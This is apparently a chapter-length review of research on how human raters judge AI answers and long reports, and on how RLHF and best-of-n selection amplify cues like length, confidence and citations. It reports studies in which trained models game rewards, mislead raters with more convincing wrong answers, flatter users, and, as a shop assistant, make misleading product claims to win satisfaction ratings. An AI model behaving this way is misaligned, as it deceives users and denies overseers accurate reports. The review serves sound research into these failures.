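Raters can also notice, without checking an answer, how confident it sounds, how technical its language is and whether it cites sources. These cues are often useful when people judge each other. A plumber who says "it's the valve" has usually seen the fault before, and one who keeps getting it wrong loses customers. A language model can write the same sentence about any boiler, whether or not the valve is at fault.

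### How much false statements lower a rating

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined what a single quality score measures. They collected 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. Four language models wrote most of the responses. One group of crowdworkers scored each response from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same responses for ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition, irrelevance and refusing a reasonable request.

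The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. False statements and statements that misrepresented the user's request lowered it much less. False statements take more work to find than refusals, which are obvious at a glance. The error checkers also agreed less about false statements (0.64, against 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement).

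This doesn't prove that people care little about the truth, because the estimate could be too low. Crowdworkers labeled the errors, and any false statements they missed could have lowered it. Inaccurate scores could have had the same effect in the study by Jahan and colleagues.

To check that people were paying attention, the researchers sometimes included an answer that the model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no less factually accurate, yet the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first, and that it affects which errors they think they see. Checking for errors also affected the overall scores, which depended more on the errors people had found if they had just checked for them.

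### False statements in confident answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues had models write 1,500 more texts, most of them under hidden instructions about style. Some instructions were to write in a cautious, uncertain tone and others in an authoritative one. Others were to use either short, simple words or complex language and technical terms.

The instructions could also change the content. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about this, described how to make ordinary gin and suggested asking a friend. With the authoritative instruction, it gave a recipe. To find out how many errors each style contained, the researchers therefore carefully labelled 300 texts themselves for each kind of error. They excluded refusals, because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

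| Instruction | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Short words, simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language, technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the cautious texts contained the most errors and the authoritative ones the fewest. By the researchers' labels, the authoritative texts had about twice as many errors as the cautious ones. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they missed 43% of the faulty texts in the cautious style and 91% in the authoritative style.

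The crowdworkers had little time to do better. They were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of texts they checked and typically made over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair.

The crowdworkers also missed repetition, which anyone can see, so lack of time or knowledge doesn't fully explain what they missed. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the authoritative texts, while the crowdworkers found it in only 1.2%. For texts written without a style instruction, the researchers found it in 5.1% and the crowdworkers in 3.2%. An authoritative tone seems to make people less critical in general.

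A third group rated how assertive and how complex each text was. Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, where 1 is a perfect match. Hosking and colleagues point out that they can't tell which causes which, since a good answer may come across as more assertive. The form also asked how "assertive and persuasive" each text was, and people find better answers more persuasive.

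All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer errors on such simple requests. The researchers also served as the experts, and they acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased. They labelled only about 60 texts per style, so the exact error rates are uncertain. But the crowdworkers' figure for authoritative texts could be right only if about nine in ten of the errors the researchers found were not real errors.

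### Technical language

The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of the texts with technical language and 25.0% of those with simple language, so a rater would have had some reason to treat technical language as a sign of accuracy. But the difference is only about four texts, and the crowdworkers' error reports hardly differed between the two kinds of text.

When instructed to use technical language, the model was also instructed to write like an expert, which may have improved the content. Instructing it to sound authoritative and very knowledgeable brought no such benefit. Neither result shows the effect of adding jargon to an answer without changing anything else.

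### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The questions were trivia or came from multiple-choice exams, and most participants knew little about the subjects.

The study scored people on how well they told right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a person would have more confidence in a randomly drawn right answer than in a randomly drawn wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which people couldn't see, scored 75% to 78%. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and the explanations didn't convey much of it.

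In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The shortest version was a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The longest typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the bare statements, a difference that Steyvers and colleagues attribute to chance.

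A long explanation gives the reader reasoning to check. For example, one question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and a physics student could have checked the explanation's reasoning about their velocity. Most participants apparently couldn't check explanations this way. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers, though they may have misjudged their own knowledge. The questions also had short answers, and people may read a long answer to an open question differently.

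### Raters' dislike of hedging

A hedge is a phrase that expresses uncertainty, such as "I think" or "perhaps". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for hedges in public preference datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters therefore seem to prefer plain statements to either hedged or emphatic ones.

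People read a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game in which they saw the beginning of an AI's reply and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it was plain or emphatic, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it began with a hedge. A preference for plain statements can therefore favour models that sound sure.

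The differences in the datasets are small, and raters may have had good reasons for them. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their certainty, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones, so raters who rejected hedged answers may partly have been rejecting wrong ones. But the reward model penalized hedging much more than the raters' choices would suggest. For questions about capital cities, it gave plain replies an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86.

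This causes problems when an answer should express uncertainty. Suppose someone asks whether they can knock down the wall between their kitchen and living room. Answer A is "Yes, that is normally just a partition." Answer B is that the question doesn't show whether the wall holds up the floor above, and it suggests having a builder look at it.

B is the better answer because the question doesn't give enough information to answer it. A rater who knows nothing about building can't tell whether the question is unanswerable or the model is ignorant, so A may look like the work of the more knowledgeable model.

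Checking the facts wouldn't necessarily help B. If 70% of such walls hold nothing up, an inspection would confirm A's claim 70% of the time, while B made no claim to confirm. Whether A was worth the risk depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, sending the user to a builder earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is more than 0 only if

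$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the model needs to be more than 90% sure. When a wrong answer could make a ceiling collapse, the harm is surely greater than that, so being 70% sure isn't enough. A rater who wouldn't be hurt by the collapse and only has to say which answer is better may never think about this harm.

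### Citations

Citations show where to check a claim, so they should help a rater who doesn't know the subject, but only if the rater opens them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 12,000 votes that Arena collected in spring 2025 on models that search the web. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, as in style control. The weight on the number of citations was 0.209. If this is read in the same way as the style-control weights, an answer with one unit more citations than an equally good rival would win 55% of the time.

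The researchers then tested whether the content of the citations mattered. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model read the cited pages and decide whether each one supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.273. Either would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%.

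Most voters probably didn't open the links. If they had, and had cared what they found, irrelevant citations should have counted for less than relevant ones. Voters seemed to notice which sites the links led to, since answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse and those that cited technical sites did slightly better. These preferences could be sensible. In one case, the losing answer to a question about sports news cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information.

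Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. A model that searches more widely may both give more citations and write better answers, so voters may prefer its answers for their content. There is more direct evidence that citations make people less careful in the finding that the physicians accepted far more wrong advice when it came with a citation. A citation can also mislead people who open it, as with the real court case that supported the opposite of what the answer claimed.

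In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics judged answers from four chatbots to 23 questions over three rounds, and two others analysed their scores and comments. The raters tended to judge credibility by the number of references, and sometimes gave good scores to answers whose references were poor or didn't open. They also wanted detail that the question hadn't asked for. One rater complained that the data was "not fully justified as the response is too brief", although the analysts considered that answer clear and complete.

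The last round included some trick questions. One asked about changes in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said the charter didn't exist but then listed changes anyway, based on other UNESCO documents, and none of the three raters objected.

This is a small, qualitative study, and the long answers often had many references too, so it can't show whether length or references impressed the raters. A copying mistake also kept the researchers from assessing citations in the first round. The raters worked in a relevant field and knew the purpose of the experiment, so their mistakes are hard to attribute to inexperience. They reported being overwhelmed by the amount of checking, which may be why they counted references instead.

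### When confidence deserves trust

It makes sense to trust a confident speaker who is well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. If a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on 100 days, it rains on about 90 of them. Ignoring the forecaster's confidence would throw away useful information.

People can make good use of how confident a reply sounds when that confidence tracks accuracy. In another version of the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues made every emphatic reply right and every hedged one wrong. Players made the right decision 97% of the time, although they knew few of the answers. To estimate what would happen if a model's tone matched its internal probability, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses from their second experiment that sounded unsure when that probability was low and sure when it was high. People were better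 at telling right answers from wrong ones in those cases.

These results are compatible with those of Hosking and colleagues, whose hidden instructions set the model's tone regardless of whether the answer was right. A confident tone is informative only if the model sounds more confident when it is more likely to be right. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 75% of the time and assigns 75% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone identify the wrong answers.

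A cue can also predict accuracy across many questions but be of little use for choosing between two answers to the same question. Emphatic answers may be right more often than hedged ones mainly because models hedge on harder questions. That doesn't help a rater compare two answers to one hard question, because the difficulty is the same for both. If the answers come from different models, one model may also write "I'm sure" far more readily than the other.

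Models vary in how well they meet these conditions. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer exam questions in five languages and say how certain they were. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, but about 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong. Two versions of Llama 3.1 were about equally accurate however sure they sounded, and 39% and 49% of their strongly worded answers were wrong. A rater would therefore have had some reason to consider tone when judging GPT-4o's answers, but none when judging Llama's.

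Models may contain more information about their own reliability than their stated confidence conveys. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the stated confidence of four models with a measure based on their answer probabilities. Stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), stated confidence may be a learned way of speaking, and its calibration may not carry over to specialised subjects. Lay raters most need a reliable cue in those subjects.

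Raters also have to learn whether to trust a particular model. Players in the trivia game found out after each round whether they had decided correctly, but raters rarely get this feedback. In one version, the AI gave five confidently worded wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and was reliable afterwards. Players made the right decision in 86% of the later rounds, compared with 98% when those five answers had been right but hedged.

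Readers also have to interpret hedges the way the model uses them, and whether they do depends on the language. GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, as Japanese speakers usually do in writing. But Rathi and colleagues found that the same bilingual person was more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English.

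## What happens when models are trained on these judgments

If raters reward length or an assertive tone, a model trained on their ratings can learn to write longer or more assertive answers without making them more accurate. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases like this, where a model scores higher on the measured reward without getting better at the intended task. Length and tone can then become less useful to raters as signs of accuracy.

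### How selection weakens a cue

Developers can use a reward model without further training. They have a language model write several answers to a question, use the reward model to score them, and keep the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-n selection, is simple enough that we can calculate its effect on quality.

Suppose the reward model gives each answer the score r = aq + bs, where q is the answer's quality, s is the strength of a cue such as tidy layout, and a and b are their weights. We measure q and s in standard deviations from the average answer and assume both follow a normal distribution. For now, we also assume that tidy answers are no better or worse than untidy ones.

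The scores then have a standard deviation of √(a² + b²), and the correlation between quality and score is a/√(a² + b²). An answer whose score is one standard deviation above average therefore has a quality of a/√(a² + b²), on average. The highest of n scores is m_n standard deviations above average, where m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying the two gives the expected quality of the chosen answer:

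$$E[q_{\text{best}}] = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\, m_n$$

With 16 answers, m_n is about 1.77. If the score depends only on quality (b = 0), the chosen answer has an expected quality of 1.77, better than about 96% of the model's answers. If quality and tidiness have equal weight (b = a), the expected quality is 1.25, better than 89%. If tidiness has three times the weight (b = 3a), the expected quality is 0.56, better than 71%, although the expected tidiness is 1.68. In that last case, the developer would need to choose from tens of millions of answers, instead of 16, to raise the expected quality to 1.77.

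In practice, tidiness may go with quality. If the correlation between them is ρ, the formula becomes

$$E[q_{\text{best}}] = \frac{a+b\rho}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2+2ab\rho}}\, m_n$$

The next table gives the expected quality of the best of 16 answers for three values of ρ.

| Weights | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| b = a | 1.25 | 1.53 | 0.88 |
| b = 3a | 0.56 | 1.22 | −0.33 |

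A positive correlation between tidiness and quality makes up for some of the loss, because choosing tidy answers also means choosing better ones. If the correlation is negative and the weight on tidiness is large, the chosen answer is worse than one picked at random.

Selection also affects what the next rater can learn from the cue. Suppose tidiness and quality have a correlation of 0.5 before selection, and the rater weights them equally. Among the chosen answers, the correlation is roughly zero. All of these answers scored well, so the untidy ones must be high in quality, while very tidy ones may have scored well with less. This cancels out the original tendency for tidy answers to be better.

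RLHF changes the model instead of choosing among its answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A larger β means that training pushes harder towards high rewards. For any property g of an answer, such as its length, the average changes by

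$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{E[e^{\beta r}]}$$

where the covariance and the average are those of the model's answers before training. The property becomes more common if high-reward answers already tended to have it, whether or not raters had a good reason to like it.

Under the assumptions of the tidiness example, this kind of training raises the averages but doesn't change the correlation between tidiness and quality. However, a cue can stop indicating quality if training changes how the model produces it. For example, a model that used to write long answers only when it had a lot to explain may learn to pad its other answers.

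### Length growth under RLHF

Researchers had noticed for years that RLHF made answers longer, but mostly treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the gain in reward came from length. They trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences, then sorted the answers from before and after training into groups of similar length. Any gain in reward within a group had to come from something other than length.

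They then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The win rates below measure how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to one from before training.

| Source of preferences | Average length in tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length rule |
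|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters (WebGPT) | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange votes | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Automatically generated (RLCD) | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length rule did about as well as the reward models, but the judges were language models, which may also favor long answers. To check this, the researchers had them judge the longest of eight answers from the model before training. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained with the length rule averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. So the judges were not just rewarding length, and the training must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out repetitive padding and led to more descriptive answers.

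The 2% figure is also uncertain, because few WebGPT answers written before training were as long as those written after it. With a stronger penalty for straying, the answers stayed shorter and the figure was 15%.

When researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model stopped favoring length. But its accuracy at predicting the raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. It had apparently learned little about those choices apart from length.

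These experiments used small models from 2023, but newer projects have had the same problem. The reward models for *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a large reasoning model, were language models, and they gave longer outputs higher scores regardless of how good the reasoning was. Fixes made before training often failed, so the developers monitored output length during training and recalibrated the reward models when it grew.

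*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a standard training method doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. A modified method, which rescales the rewards to discourage unnecessary length, left the average at 1,178 and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that correcting the scores of 33 already trained reward models for length raised their average on a standard test by 3.11 points. Training on preferences can therefore work without making answers much longer, but developers have to correct for length.

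### When wrong answers become more convincing

Training could make wrong answers harder to catch, as well as adding padding that wastes a rater's time. Wen and colleagues tested whether wrong answers became harder to catch by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which.

In the reading-comprehension task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The raters were 35 people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, earning $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers trained the model twice, once with a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments and once with one that had learned from votes on Arena. In the programming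 task described earlier, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and the two-test rule determined the model's reward.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' overall error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
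| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, although the share of correct answers barely changed. The researchers calculated the false positive rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions doesn't explain the increase in those rates. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because the reading raters used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and the programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

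The raters' comments suggest that training made the model's errors harder to spot. Before training, the model sometimes defended one answer and then the other, which gave the error away. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test the rater wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure let the rater find the mistake.

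Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the answers were correct. These models gave correct answers more often after training, and they misled raters much less than the models trained on the imperfect rewards did.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this result may come from flaws in the training. Their copies of the trained model each gave the same answer, either "A" or "B", to almost every question. They also found that the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length.

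GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. This is a model's estimate, but it is probably not far off, because GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full story. The model writing the arguments therefore had little chance of finding the right answer. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story, so it could only judge how plausible the argument sounded.

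Chandna and colleagues repeated the training but gave both models the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy now increased with reward, rising from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%. The training curves in their appendix instead show a rise from 36% to 70%.

They then cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the full story clearly mattered. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. This contradicts their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, since the newer model or the reasoning step was enough to stop it. They didn't test those two changes separately.

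The repaired experiment covers only one of the three setups, the reading task with the Arena reward model, and had no human raters. A more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but people might still find the remaining ones more convincing. Suppose the false positive rate rose from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original study, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Raters would have wrongly accepted 24% of all answers before training and 20% afterwards, even though the errors were harder to catch.

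Jiaxin Wen, the original study's first author, replied that the team had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model. Real raters with limited time can't check every answer against a long text, and the judges in earlier experiments on the same stories couldn't read them in full either. He and his co-authors also argued that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories can.

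This point has some merit. A passage of 5,000 tokens has about 3,700 words, and someone who reads 250 words a minute would read only a fifth of it in three minutes. But a rater can search the passage for a suspicious quotation, which the reward model couldn't do because it wasn't given the passage. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier experiments also had other information to help them. The original paper doesn't discuss either choice, though a table in its appendix lists the inputs without the story.

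The human results remain valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. People accepted those models' wrong answers more often after training, even though they put no less effort into judging them. The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or that the effect is usually this large, because the models had so little chance to earn reward by answering correctly. It is still a warning for developers whose reward models can't check the facts.

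The programming result has had less scrutiny. Chandna and colleagues found that the code truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. They didn't repeat that training, so nobody knows how much of the increase from 29.6% to 47.9% would remain without these limits.

### Satisfied customers and worse purchases

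*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained to please customers. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for the truth. The models came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, which describes the training.

In the main experiment, the model worked as an assistant in an online shop. It could see a table of features for three products, while the customer saw at most their prices and had to ask about the rest. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy, and chose which of two conversations it preferred. The assistant was trained on these preferences, which the simulated customer gave before finding out whether the product was any good.

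In one example, a customer needs a television with an OLED screen. The table gives no screen type for two of the televisions and lists the third as LED. Before training, the assistant explained this and offered to help look for other models. After training, it said that the two unspecified televisions could have deeper blacks and more vibrant colours, which might lead the customer to think they were OLED.

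The researchers measured how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. When the table didn't show whether it did, Llama-3-8B made this claim 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

This could have happened because training made the model worse at reading the table. To find out, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and recorded the probability p that it gave to a product having the feature. They then compared p with the model's claim to the customer, y, which is 1 if it said the product had the feature and 0 if it said it didn't. Their Bullshit Index is

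$$BI = 1 - |\mathrm{corr}(p, y)|$$

The index is close to 0 if the claims closely follow the probabilities and close to 1 if the two are nearly unrelated. Consistent lying would also give a low value, because the claims would always be the opposite of what the probabilities implied. Training raised the index by 0.285. After training, the model's multiple-choice answers still contained information about the products that its claims to customers no longer reflected.

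Meanwhile, the share of conversations that received the top satisfaction score rose to more than 80%. The *RLHS* paper also measured whether customers got what they needed. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the required feature, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price. This score fell as training continued, eventually below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. When the simulated customers gave their ratings only after learning how the purchase had turned out, both satisfaction and this score improved. This suggests that the problem came from asking for ratings too early.

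The training used no human ratings, so these results can't show how strongly real customers would reward such claims. The researchers used a language model, o3-mini, to identify techniques such as paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. They then compared its labels with those of 1,200 people in one study and 300 in another. The model matched the majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time, but the people hardly agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03 to 0.18), so the majority verdict is a poor standard for judging the model's labels.

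Training made paltering 57.8 percentage points more common in the shop, but only about 8 points more common in 2,400 other scenarios with assistants such as financial advisers and estate agents. The exact figures probably depend a lot on the shop setting, where the assistant always knew more than the customer and a false promise always looked like good service.

### Paid raters and users

A similar problem has appeared in public use. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite a report in which OpenAI attributes such changes to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in training. Chandna and colleagues accept that models in public use have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on user feedback, which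 they distinguish from paid annotators' ratings.

Developers have more control over paid raters than over users. They can instruct paid raters, pay them a bonus for accuracy, and remove those who approve everything, as Wen and colleagues did during practice rounds. Paid raters also have little reason to care whether an answer flatters the person who asked. Users may later find out whether the advice worked, but they usually rate the answer before then. A user who asks a chatbot to confirm that their business plan is sound may give a higher rating to an answer that does so.

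Arena's voters are users in this sense, since they write the questions they vote on. In the experiment that Chandna and colleagues repaired, the reward model was trained on such votes, yet accuracy still improved. But the questions came from a reading test and contained no opinion for the model to agree with, so the experiment provides little evidence about flattery.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement. They took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting they weren't sure. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

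The researchers then applied best-of-n selection to ordinary responses. Choosing from more responses made the selected one more likely to agree with the user's mistake on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. A reward model can therefore also make a model more likely to correct people. The original 128 responses came from explicit instructions to agree or to correct, so they may differ from each other more than a model's normal responses do. Even so, their scores predicted whether selection would increase or decrease agreement.

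A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but applying it requires a program that reliably detects such agreement. Agreement is difficult to detect when a response supports the user only through what it emphasises or leaves out, and a model might learn to agree in ways the program misses.

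Raters may favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief because agreeing seems kind, or because they hold the belief themselves. In the second case, the bias should be stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, since someone who writes a question based on a misconception probably believes it. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect training on users' ratings of answers to their own questions to produce more sycophantic models than training on independent people's ratings, though they haven't tested this. A developer could test it by having paid raters judge the same conversations that users had rated, then training a separate model on each set of ratings.

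## How people judge long reports

Most of the answers described so far take a few minutes to read, but AI systems also write reports that run to many pages. Deep research systems search the web or a collection of scientific papers, then write up what they find, with citations. People rate these reports too, often by choosing the better of two.

### What changes with length

As with shorter answers, the chance of an error grows with the number of claims, but a report can have far more of them. If each claim has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance that a report with m claims has no errors is

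$$(1-e)^m$$

Suppose each claim in a report has a 1% chance of being wrong. A report with 10 claims is then free of errors 90% of the time, and a report with 200 claims only 13% of the time. For the longer report to be free of errors 90% of the time, the system could get only about one claim in 1,900 wrong.

In practice, errors often occur in groups, because a system that misreads a source may repeat the mistake later. If the 200 claims formed 40 groups of five that were always right or wrong together, 67% of the reports would have no errors, but every report with an error would have at least five.

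Many long reports contain some error, so a rater has to compare how many errors two reports have and how much they matter. Spot checks don't help much. Suppose two reports have 200 claims each, with two errors in one and four in the other. A rater who checks ten random claims in each, and recognises every error among them, will find nothing wrong with either report 73% of the time.

Raters can find some errors only by comparing distant passages. Suppose a report on whether a town should buy electric buses gives the longest daily route as 260 km on page 3, then recommends a bus on page 14 that runs 220 km on an overnight charge. Both figures may be accurate, so a rater who checks each against its source finds no problem, yet the bus can't complete the route. Ten claims form 45 pairs, and 200 claims form 19,900. The claims in most pairs are unrelated, but the rater has to remember page 3 well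 enough to notice when a later claim conflicts with it.

A long report can also be good in some parts and bad in others. The bus report might have an excellent chapter on costs and a useless one on charging, and a single score has to cover both. Averaging several people's scores also hides their disagreements, as it would have with the psychiatrists' ratings. *DRBench Pro* (2026) had three PhD-level annotators rate each report from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality, and used the average of their ratings as the reference score.

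### Experts checking claims in their own field

Raters also get tired. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried to verify deep research reports themselves and found that one report could contain hundreds of claims and a single difficult claim could take hours to check. Annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse as they went on. *DeepFact* gives no figures for this decline, but if it is typical, raters will miss more errors near the end of a report than near the beginning.

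For the main study, the researchers recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant field. The students wrote their own research questions, and each chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. They judged about 40 claims per report, which the researchers had picked because they were important or likely to be wrong. Roughly a quarter of the claims had known answers, and most of these were true sentences that the researchers had altered to be false. The students knew the set contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

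Working without AI help, the students judged only 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly, getting 56 of the 143 in the test data wrong. Because 120 of those claims were false, a person who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The students accepted between 33 and 56 of the false claims. Their false positive rate was therefore 28% if they wrongly rejected all 23 true claims, and 47% if they judged all the true claims correctly. These bounds assume that the score depended only on whether a student accepted or rejected a claim.

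Excluding the planted errors, 27.0% of the reports' claims in the test data lacked support, or about nine per report. The sample favoured risky claims, so this percentage is not the error rate of a whole report. The systems date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

### Ranking three reports at a time

Raters who only have to say which report is better can skip most of this checking. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI tested how informative such preferences are. They hired five experts through Upwork, four in computer science and one in mathematics, for about $31 an hour.

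For each of 200 computer science questions, two experts each read reports from three systems and awarded them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes. The reports came from six systems, including OpenAI's Deep Research, Perplexity and two of the institute's own. Each question produced three pairs of reports to compare, for a total of 600.

The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts (one report, the other or a tie) would produce 33% agreement. This strict count includes as disagreements the pairs where one expert chose a tie and the other chose a winner. Hwang and colleagues write that half credit for such cases would raise agreement to 82.9%. That can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit would fit the 82.9% figure. If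 that is what they used, the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs, and most of their disagreements were about whether either report was better.

The researchers then compared the experts' preferences with the scores of an LLM judge. The judge scored each report on how much of the expected content it covered, how well it kept to the question, whether its citations supported its claims, and whether each citation was relevant. Averaged over the questions, the judge's ranking of the six systems had a correlation of 0.40 with the experts' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For individual reports, the correlation was only 0.25. On the pairs where the experts agreed with each other, the correlation was 0.60 for systems and 0.36 for individual reports.

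Averaging over many comparisons helps because chance errors cancel out. Suppose raters prefer the better system's report 60% of the time. A single comparison then favours the worse system 40% of the time, but over 100 questions the better system will win a majority about 97% of the time. This is good enough for a leaderboard, but it doesn't help a reader decide which of two particular reports to rely on.

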